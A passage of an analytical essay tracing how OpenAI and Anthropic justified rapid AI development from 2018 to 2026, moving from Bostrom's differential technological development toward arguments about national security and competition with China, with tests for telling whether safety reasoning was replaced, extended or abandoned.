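# From differential development to national security: how frontier AI labs justified speed, 2024 to 2026

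## Differential development, and three ways a justification can change

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Leaders of several of these companies have described advanced AI as a danger to humanity but have kept building it, so they have needed a justification. Until about mid-2024 they usually gave the safety-first rationale, that a lab builds advanced AI so that careful developers lead and safety work keeps pace with capability. From 2024 the labs increasingly used a national-security framing in their essays and policy submissions, arguing that AI must advance quickly because democracies, led by the United States, must stay ahead of China or other authoritarian states.

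The safety-first rationale derives from a philosophical idea called differential technological development. One can also trace the national-security framing to this idea, though that link is open to dispute.

### The order of arrival

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. He argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, even if it is banned, because the world has many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. A leaky ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may still do enough good, but a single breach of a ban on microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

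On this view, people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps the order in which they appear. Bostrom's principle is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The principle does not call for halting technology altogether. Bostrom defined existential disaster broadly enough to include a permanent failure to develop technology.

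In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg observes that people could have discovered vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Had they done so, he argues, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics. Both technologies would still exist, and only their timing would differ. He therefore restates the principle as using the ways one technology reduces another's risks, "by affecting their relative timing".

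In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom answered the objection that differential development can't work because somebody will build whatever can be built. The relevant page, which the introductory forum post *Differential technological development* reproduces, describes a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a risky field and scientists who protest that researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway. Bostrom called the scientists' premise the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. He argued that this doesn't make the policymaker's effort futile, because even if a technology is bound to arrive, it still matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". Much of the later disagreement concerns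 who develops the technology.

The principle is usually associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom led until it closed in 2024, but it is older than the institute, since the original journal version of *Existential Risks* carries a Yale address. The institute did much to spread such ideas, and according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about it in a 2025 book, its researchers helped bring the concept of superintelligent AI to best-seller lists, academic study and the headquarters of the United Nations. Several people with ties to the institute, including Sandberg, later gave the principle a full academic treatment in *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which uses low-emission energy as its model of a technology whose early arrival reduces harm. In the forum post announcing the paper, they wrote that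 the idea had been discussed fairly widely, but only "within a limited community".

### Technologies or developers

There are two ways to apply the principle to AI, and they lead to quite different advice.

On the technology reading, differential development concerns the order in which kinds of technology are developed. Methods for controlling and understanding AI systems, and defences against their misuse, should be ready before the systems that make them necessary. This is the plain sense of the 2002 definition, and it is still in use. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, invokes differential technology development in *Preparing for Launch*, where it looks for the right sequence of technologies and for projects that help defence more than offence.

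The technology reading has its own difficulties. It can be hard to decide which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. It sounds defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Protection may also not be good enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic on this point because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, though it allows that faster defensive work could avoid some risks.

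In the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who later worked at OpenAI, objected that "AI" is too broad a category for differential development and that people need to apply the idea within the field. He also suggested that safety and capability might sometimes support each other, for instance if the industry concentrated on systems that work closely with people over long periods. If he is right, it may be hard to tell whether a given piece of research advances safety or capability. A lab can then describe almost any capability work as a contribution to safety, and sometimes the description will be correct.

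On the developer reading, differential development means that careful developers should build the same technology before careless ones do. If advanced AI is coming whatever any single actor does, then who builds it first may be the only thing left to influence. OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's early statements both contain versions of this idea.

Bostrom's own text gives the developer reading some support. In 2002, after saying which technologies to hasten and which to delay, he turned to developments that help offence and defence equally. He wrote that these are neutral for security "unless done by countries we identify as responsible", in which case they are an advantage because they widen those countries' technological lead over potential enemies. He also thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it would help with other risks, above all nanotechnology. Nielsen calls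 that passage remarkable and doubts that many people today would count work on superintelligence as an application of the principle. He points out that such a system would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, but adds, with some unease, that using superintelligence for protective ends may turn out to be essential.

The same reasoning becomes an argument about China if "responsible country" replaces "careful company" and "authoritarian rival" replaces "careless company". The half of the principle about slowing things down also applies, because a government can slow a rival by denying it the advanced chips that provide compute, the computing power developers need to train and run AI models. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, here mainly American limits on sales to China.

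Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that such limits work best when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one authority makes the decisions. American attempts to restrict the spread of encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is so easy to distribute. Chips are a better candidate for restriction. Nielsen mentions ASML, the Dutch firm with a near-monopoly on advanced lithography machines. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict its sales to China. He thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up, though he says this rests on conversations with people in the industry. But many people want AI, which by Sandberg's criteria counts against a lasting ban, and none of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective.

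### Is the ancestry genuine?

A numerical example shows what the developer reading assumes. Suppose a careful developer who builds advanced AI causes an expected harm of 20 on some scale, a careless one would cause 50, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the careless developer goes ahead if the careful one holds back. Holding back then has an expected harm of 45, compared with 20 for building, so the careful developer should build. This is a respectable argument that relies only on safety.

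But the answer depends on the assumptions. If an agreement could cut the chance that the rival goes ahead to 30 per cent, the figure for holding back would fall to 15, making it the better choice. If competition led the careful developer to skimp on precautions, its own figure of 20 would rise. The calculation also assumes that arriving first prevents the rival from doing its damage later, so anyone making the argument needs to explain what happens after the careful side wins.

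Bostrom described a cruder version of this argument in a passage of *Superintelligence* that the same forum post reproduces. If a technology gives a small benefit to its inventors and their country but does a larger harm to everybody, a largely altruistic person may reason that the harm will happen anyway, so they might as well secure the benefit for their own nation. Bostrom suggested that this might explain why researchers call funding cuts futile but never say the same of funding increases. In this version, the lead doesn't reduce the harm and only determines who gets the benefit.

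So when a lab or a government argues that it must move fast to keep China from winning, it can claim that its argument derives from Bostrom's principle only if the lead reduces danger. Even then the claim is disputable. The sentence about responsible countries covers developments that help offence and defence equally, and nobody has established that frontier AI is one of them. Bostrom also did not say who decides which countries are responsible, and officials in Beijing would presumably give a different list from officials in Washington.

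In the rest of the 2002 paper, Bostrom mostly favoured cooperation. He worried that "less scrupulous countries" would forge ahead despite a ban, and he defended pre-emptive action by a powerful nation or a coalition, with force as a last resort. But in his example the coalition restricts a dangerous technology until countermeasures exist, rather than racing to expand it. He also recommended a gradual move away from "seeking national security through unilateral strength" and towards an international system that could prevent arms races.

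The 2014 book goes further. According to the summary of its chapter on collaboration in *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom warned that several projects close to success might all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. He and others have also modelled this dynamic formally. He proposed a common good principle, under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. More recently, the philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author argued in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a poor choice for powerful nations even if they consider only their own interests, because its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.

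On balance, the national-security framing is weakly connected to Bostrom's principle. He allowed that a lead held by responsible countries could be an advantage, but he did not justify racing in general.

### Three outcomes and three tests

If a lab justified speed by citing safety in 2023 and competition with China in 2026, its justification may have changed in one of three ways.

- **Replaced.** The China reason carries the case for speed alone. Safety may still appear in the document, but the argument for going fast would be just as strong without it.
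- **Extended.** The lab presents the lead over China as a means to safety. The buffer argument, on which a lead is time that democracies can spend on making AI safe, is the clearest example.
- **Abandoned.** The lab withdraws promises to hold back, whatever its words say.

"Replaced" and "extended" describe a lab's arguments, while "abandoned" describes its conduct and can apply alongside either. A lab might sincerely say that it wants a lead to have time for safety work, and in the same month drop the rule that would have made it use the time that way.

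Three tests help tell these outcomes apart. The first is to identify the reason the lab gives for speed. One way to do this is to remove every mention of China and see whether an argument for going fast remains, then do the same with every mention of safety.

The second test is how a lab proposes to use the lead, meaning the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. A lab may propose to spend those months on safety research, to use them to bargain for an international agreement, or simply to keep them. If nobody can say when the lead would be large enough to justify slowing down, it is doubtful that its purpose is safety.

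The third test is what the lab commits itself to do, which is very little if it only says that safety matters. A promise to stop training or withhold a model under stated conditions is a stronger commitment, particularly if outsiders can tell when those conditions have been met.

The first two tests depend on what labs write, and labs write for particular readers. A lab writing to an American government that cares about China will discuss China, and its silence about safety there is weak evidence that its reasons have changed. Comparing a lab's statements to different audiences is therefore more informative than reading any one of them alone. A withdrawn commitment is better evidence, although a lab can have good reasons for withdrawing one, such as finding that the rule was unworkable or measured the wrong thing.

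## What OpenAI and Anthropic said before mid-2024

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had run much of its research, left with colleagues to found Anthropic, which they presented as a company that would put safety first. Both companies explained why they were building a technology they feared, and their texts from 2018 to 2023 are the baseline for measuring later changes.

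### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI's Charter, a one-page statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and stated OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled even if its work only helped others achieve this.

OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI changes society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. This is a mild form of the developer reading of differential development, since the Charter does not claim that anyone else is careless.

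In the best-known passage of its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

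On the third test, the commitment is strong, because few companies promise to help a competitor win, but its trigger is weak. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed, and a company with a lot of money at stake could easily conclude that a rival fell short on either count.

OpenAI's Charter names no country. It refers to a "global community" working on AGI's challenges, and its promise to assist a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first would, as worded, cover a Chinese project. Someone who believed that democracies must reach AGI before China would almost certainly have included an exception.

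### Gradual release and a cap on growth

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a fuller strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that labs should release a series of gradually stronger systems, so that people can see what each one does and governments can write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. He warned that if a lab works in private and then unveils something close to AGI, society has only one chance to get it right.

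Altman also rejected a sharp division between safety and capability, because OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. It mattered, he wrote, that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". This is close to Bostrom's principle, but it puts no limit on speed. Suppose a lab makes 100 units of capability progress and 10 of safety progress in one year, then 150 and 16 in the next. The ratio rises from 10 to 10.7 per cent, while the yearly gap grows from 90 units to 134. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so outsiders could not check the ratio.

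Altman came closest to arguing for speed in a footnote. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. He expected an early arrival to make coordination easier. He also expected it to make the later stages more gradual, because developers would have a smaller stock of idle chips, known as an overhang, to use on a new method all at once. His argument was only about safety and did not involve China.

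Altman pointed to several existing constraints, including a cap on investors' returns and a non-profit board that could override the company's commercial interests. He also said that OpenAI would submit to independent audits, and that "at some point" it might be important to get outside review before training a system, or for the most advanced labs to agree to limit the growth of compute. He thought labs would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

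One sentence in the post fits the later national-security framing. After warning that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, Altman added that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". He drew no conclusion from this about how fast OpenAI should go.

Three months later Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed that major governments set up a joint project, or that the leading developers agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. This is an early proposal for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can catch up. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to audit any project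 above a set level of capability or compute. Smaller models would be exempt from these rules.

The three founders then asked why anyone should build superintelligence at all. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky" because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing. A ban would need something like global surveillance and might still fail. Bostrom's scientists reasoned in much the same way when they protested that researchers elsewhere would do the work anyway. But the difficulty of stopping a technology is not in itself a reason to speed it up. The founders did not treat it as one, since they proposed a cap on growth in the same post, and they did not mention China.

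On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei both signed it. The statement contains no argument for speed, no position on who should lead and no commitment to act. It matters here because both chief executives acknowledged the danger while continuing to build AI.

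OpenAI made its most measurable promise in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* pledged 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured so far to a new team, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

### Altman in Beijing

On 10 June 2023 Altman spoke by video to a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He said China should play a key part in shaping safety rules and that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2023) quoted him as saying China has some of the world's best AI talent and that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what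 people intend, "requires the best minds from around the world".

Altman's remarks are weaker evidence than the Charter, because a speaker at a Chinese conference has an obvious reason to be polite about China. But they agree with what OpenAI was publishing for readers elsewhere. Less than three weeks earlier, its founders had proposed an inspectorate covering every large project, which would be of little use without Beijing's participation. Altman's appearance was not unusual. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* reported about a dozen prominent American and British participants, and a representative of Anthropic also spoke.

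Altman's warning in February about an autocratic regime is consistent with all of this. Someone who fears that one government will get a decisive lead can try to outrun it or bring it into an agreement, and in 2023 Altman publicly recommended an agreement.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic published its main account of itself, *Core views on AI safety*, in March 2023. One of the key goals in it is to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which is almost Bostrom's wording. The company said it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but it had to prepare for the outcome it expected.

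Anthropic said it built large models because safety research needs them. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods don't work on small models at all, and a method that works at one size may fail at another. Anthropic also believed that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

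Anthropic acknowledged the risk, writing that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards. This plan became the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023.

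Anthropic also described what would make it change course. It considered three possible worlds, in which making AI safe is easy, hard or practically impossible. If it were practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent dangerous AI. In a slightly better case, it would help halt progress while researchers looked for a solution. Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in the worst world until it had enough evidence to the contrary. But signs of that world could be "sudden and hard to spot", and the company did not say which findings would be enough to make it stop.

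*Core views* treats competition between countries as a hazard. Anthropic feared that rapid progress would set off races in which "corporations or nations" deploy systems they can't trust. The document's case for building AI doesn't depend on anything it says about nations.

Anthropic responded to competition between companies with the idea of a race to the top, in which a careful, commercially successful lab pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. If customers came to prefer Anthropic's models because they were tested more thoroughly, rivals would have a commercial motive to do the same testing, and regulators could see that it is practical. This requires Anthropic to sell models good enough for rivals to notice, which gives it another reason to stay near the frontier. The mechanism also works only on companies that face the same customers, critics or regulators, so it is poorly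 suited to influencing a laboratory in Beijing.

### Amodei before the Senate

In July 2023, Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he gave three reasons for developing AI despite its severe risks. First, he argued that the benefits would be profound. Second, he argued that if the United States gave up the technology, its power and dangers would pass to "adversaries who do not share our values". Third, he argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a lab at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn others.

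The second answer is a national-security argument, though Amodei did not name the adversaries. It supported his case but was not essential, because the benefits and the safety argument did not depend on it.

In most of the testimony, though, "national security" meant protecting the country from criminals or terrorists using AI, and the remedy was testing. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could help somebody make a biological weapon. The models could supply some of the specialised steps that people can't find in textbooks, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two or three years.

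His first recommendation was that the United States protect the AI supply chain, both to keep its lead and to stop "bad actors" from getting the technology. He listed chipmaking machines, chips and trained models, which thieves could copy from a company's servers. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so he was backing an existing policy and asking the government to extend it to the security of AI companies, including his own.

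The second recommendation was compulsory testing at regular points during training and again before release. Amodei warned that, because AI systems are so hard to control, strict standards might cause a substantial slowdown and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He argued that controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to hold its own companies to strict standards and still keep its lead. In his spoken remarks, he warned against ceding that lead "to adversaries", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

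This is an early form of the buffer argument, in which the United States uses the time it gains to impose rules that slow its own companies. Amodei's own figures suggest how much that time might matter. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips were doubling in speed every one or two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply effective computing power roughly six to twenty times a year, so a rival six months behind on the same path would have about 2.4 to 4.5 times less of it.

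The testimony therefore does well on the second test, because Amodei said what the lead was for, though not how large it had to be. On the third, it depended mostly on law. Anthropic had just joined six other companies in making voluntary commitments at the White House, which the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei asked Congress to go further and make testing mandatory. Another witness, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted secure laboratories to work on defences against rogue AI under multilateral oversight, to reduce the danger of an arms race.

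### How much of the later argument was already there

By the end of July 2023, the labs had already made several national-security arguments. Altman had said that an autocracy with a decisive lead could be as harmful as a misaligned machine. Amodei had said that American restraint would hand the technology to adversaries, that the United States should protect its lead by controlling chips, and that the lead would allow time for safety rules. For Anthropic at least, some of the national-security framing therefore predates 2024.

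In the main texts, neither company claimed that rivalry rules out slowing down. Altman wanted labs to be able to slow down together, OpenAI's founders proposed an annual cap, and Amodei defended a possible slowdown before senators while also discussing adversaries. In 2023, America's lead was treated as a reason it could accept rules. The two companies also started from different positions. OpenAI wrote one sentence about autocracies in a long post and otherwise asked for worldwide cooperation, so its position had to change more than Anthropic's.

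### Did the safety-first rationale license acceleration?

The most serious objection to the safety-first rationale is that it let people who were worried about AI speed it up with a clear conscience. Scott Alexander made a version of this objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret its past drilling and has no plans to stop, but promises to do an excellent job on the climate at some indefinite point in the future. Altman's repeated use of "at some point" makes the comparison understandable. Alexander also wondered whether OpenAI's commercial interests would lead it to wait for a final proof of danger that never comes.

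Other critics look at what Anthropic's founders did before they left OpenAI. In 2019 several of them worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much better a model becomes as developers add data and compute. Anthropic says this team also led the training of GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued for scaling as fast as possible and then holding the model back, to give OpenAI a long lead in which to make it safe. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and the model prompted researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for similar resources.

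Hao disputes the labs' usual reply that somebody else would have done it soon. She concludes that neither Silicon Valley nor China put really large sums into scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it could make money. If she is right, the example in the previous section needs changing, because it assumed that the rival's 90 per cent chance of going ahead did not depend on what the careful developer does. Suppose instead that the rival has a 30 per cent chance of going ahead alone but a 60 per cent chance once the careful developer has shown the way, and that being first does not prevent the rival's harm. Holding back then has an expected harm of 15, while building has an expected harm of 50, of which 20 comes from the careful developer and 30 from the rival. The labs could answer that Google had invented the underlying technique and would have scaled it within a few years. That may be true,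 but Bostrom's principle is about timing, and a few years is a lot of time for safety research.

A better reply is that slower progress would have left a larger overhang of unused computing power. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later judged that this was true, and guessed that avoiding the overhang was worth more than all the additional safety research a delay would have allowed. Critics respond that when labs buy chips to use up the overhang, manufacturers make more chips. Anthropic can also argue that much of its safety research would have been impossible on small models.

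Anthropic gave critics more to object to after *Core views*. In April 2023, a month after it appeared, TechCrunch reported on an investor presentation in which the company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, competed directly with OpenAI's best model. Some early supporters say Anthropic's leaders had given them the impression that the company would not push the frontier. In *Core views*, Anthropic had committed only to being "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities.

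Amodei still defends the choice in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he also says that the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time. He describes Anthropic's course as "a middle way". He writes that building too fast is reckless, but that not building deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He says the founders have faced this dilemma since the beginning. This argument is closer to his Senate testimony than to *Core views*, whose argument does not involve authoritarian powers.

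The critics have good grounds for saying that safety-minded people made AI arrive sooner. Whether that made AI more dangerous depends on how much safety research the larger models made possible and how large the overhang would have been otherwise, and nobody has measured either. This is a reason to give more weight to the labs' promises than to their forecasts, because a lab that might be wrong about the benefits of speed can still say when it would stop pressing ahead.

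### The Charter in 2026

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause was the clearest promise of that kind, but its present standing is unclear. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not mention the Charter or the clause. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That June, OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with the same five principles, but its website still carried the Charter, with the clause intact, late in the month.

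The nearest replacement in the new principles is Altman's statement that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects until they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems, "before proceeding further with our work". This could mean stopping, and it is broader than what it replaces because it does not depend on a competitor being close to success. It is weaker because it is an expectation rather than a commitment and has no trigger. OpenAI also no longer offers to let another project finish first.

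Altman may have stopped believing that anyone should help a single project reach AGI, even a careful one. In a blog post that same month, which Euronews quoted, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, which is separate from the Charter, when it restructured as a for-profit business (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, *Fortune*). The Charter's mission sentence never contained the word, and Altman repeated its goal of benefiting all of humanity in April 2026. By the third test, OpenAI has not formally abandoned its 2018 promise, but it no longer lists that promise among the principles that guide its work.

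## OpenAI and "democratic AI", 2024 to 2026

In February 2023, Sam Altman mentioned the danger of an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in AI in one sentence of a long post. On 25 July 2024, he devoted a Washington Post article, "Who will control the future of AI?", to the subject. The article promoted "democratic AI", OpenAI's term for AI that the United States and its allies build and spread, as opposed to authoritarian AI. OpenAI has since based much of its policy writing on the term.

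### The op-ed of July 2024

Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and described two possible futures (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*). In one, the United States and its allies develop AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to it. In the other, governments or movements with different values use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He said America was ahead but authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. He cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world.

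Axios, which interviewed Altman before the article appeared, quoted his prediction that authoritarian regimes, if they succeeded, would keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. He also predicted that they would force companies to hand over user data, and build new spying tools and cyberweapons. These are all harms that people cause using AI that obeys them. In 2023 Altman had worried first about a superintelligence that nobody controls, and only then about autocrats.

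He made four proposals. The first was for American companies and the government to quickly develop better security for data centres, so that hackers can't steal training data or model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The second was to build far more infrastructure, which he called "destiny". He argued that laying fibre-optic cable early had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades, and he wanted far more data centres and power plants for the same reason. The third, "commercial diplomacy", meant clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips and training data companies may keep in data centres abroad.

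Safety came up mainly in the fourth proposal, which called for new models for setting global norms. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* reports that Altman wanted these norms to focus on safety and to give the Global South a role. He suggested two institutions as models. One was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI's founders had also used as a model in 2023, when they proposed an inspectorate. The other was ICANN, which the American government set up in 1998 to keep the internet's naming system consistent. ICANN doesn't carry out inspections, so the inspectorate proposed fourteen months earlier was now only one of the possibilities.

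The security proposal has some safety value, because a thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards. Altman also argued that the world can maximize AI's benefits and limit its risks only if the democratic vision prevails. He thus treated the lead as a condition of safety, but did not explain what the leader would do to reduce the risks or how long a lead that would take.

The weakest part of the article is its claim that there is no third option. OpenAI had proposed one in 2023, an agreed cap on the growth of frontier AI. Altman could reply that authoritarian governments would never honour such a cap. That is a serious argument, but he would need to make it, and thirteen months earlier he had told an audience in Beijing that global cooperation had never mattered more.

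The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for binding safety laws, answered Altman's op-ed the day it was published. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety component "vaporware", meaning software that is advertised but never shipped. He said Altman was asking for investments that would benefit his own business, calling for no immediate regulation, and making vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. The criticism is fair on timing, because two of the four proposals asked the government to act soon on matters of direct use to OpenAI, while the one about safety had no date.

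Other readers focused on OpenAI's financial interests. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that every emerging industry tries to present itself as a national champion that the government should subsidise. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted that Altman worried about hackers stealing AI companies' training data but not about the companies taking that data from its creators. OpenAI would have wanted more data centres and power plants even if China had no AI industry, so it had a reason to make the argument about China whether or not it was true.

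### The Economic Blueprint and the White House request

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, OpenAI published an Economic Blueprint for American policymakers. Its February update, *AI in America* (2025), called AI "a race America can and must win" and said that winning depended on chips, data, energy and talent. It compared AI with the car industry, which grew up in America instead of Britain, where the Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag and limited cars to four miles an hour.

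The blueprint also contains OpenAI's first full definition of democratic AI, which has three principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct AI as they see fit in return for following "common-sense standards", and a ban on governments using AI to control their citizens or threaten other states. The definition addresses safety through those standards, but it does not address who should decide how powerful AI becomes, or when.

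In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into an AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March, according to Just Security. It received over 10,000 comments (White House, 2025), including submissions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In OpenAI's reply, dated 13 March, the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), opened with an executive order in which Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global dominance" in AI. He then wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

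Lehane's main evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had startled investors in January. He wrote that R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but that it showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He made five requests and cited China in support of each.

**Relief from state laws.** By Lehane's count, American states had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. He argued that China gained from them through "regulatory arbitrage", because a state can enforce its law more easily against a company in San Francisco than against one in Hangzhou, so only the American company is burdened. He proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies would share information and models with the federal government for testing. In return they would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such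 rules was SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

If Chinese developers escape a state's law, governments can exempt American developers too or keep products that break the law off the market. OpenAI asked for an exemption from state safety rules, but elsewhere in the submission it wanted partner countries to ban Chinese chips and models, so it did not regard Chinese products as beyond the reach of law.

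American courts allow some uses of copyrighted works without permission as fair use, and OpenAI wanted this to cover training AI models. Lehane first made a legal argument, unrelated to China, that models learn patterns from works and do not reproduce them for readers. He then argued that Chinese developers will use copyrighted data regardless, so if American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

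That conclusion is far too strong for its premises. American companies that lost fair use could still buy licences, as some publishers would like, so they would pay more for data rather than have none. Lehane wrote in the same submission that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, mainly compute and data. Read literally, with base-10 logarithms, this rule gives a developer with 100 units of resources a score of 2.00 and one with 80 units a score of 1.90. Data and compute aren't so interchangeable in practice, but under OpenAI's own rule a developer with a shortfall would lose some capability, not the whole race. It is also odd to accuse China's rulers of treating the violation of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", and then use that violation as a reason to give American rights-holders less.

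The Biden administration had drawn up a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. Lehane proposed keeping the tiers but expanding the top one to include countries that commit to using AI in ways that promote their citizens' freedoms, and removing the limits on how much compute those countries could buy. The middle tier would shrink to countries that had let chips leak to China. The bottom tier would be China and a few countries aligned with it, which the United States would prohibit from using "democratic AI systems". Using marketing terms, he called the whole world minus China and its allies the "total addressable market", and the countries that would rather build on American technology the "serviceable" part of it.

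The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* calls this "a fair description of OpenAI's addressable market". The article contrasts OpenAI's wish to spread American AI with Anthropic's wish to withhold chips, and finds self-interest on both sides. OpenAI's approach has a strategic case, because countries that run their hospitals and ministries on an American supplier's models will not easily switch to a Chinese one. But the approach does not slow AI development, and wider sales make the labs larger.

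**Infrastructure.** In its January blueprint, OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and said that any of it the United States failed to attract would go to projects backed by China. Lehane told Axios (*OpenAI's new "blueprint"*, 2025) that the choice was between America and "potentially PRC-led infrastructure", meaning infrastructure led by the People's Republic of China. By March he was writing of hundreds of billions. As in the op-ed, OpenAI presented only two options, although investors who pass over American AI projects could also choose France, Japan or government bonds.

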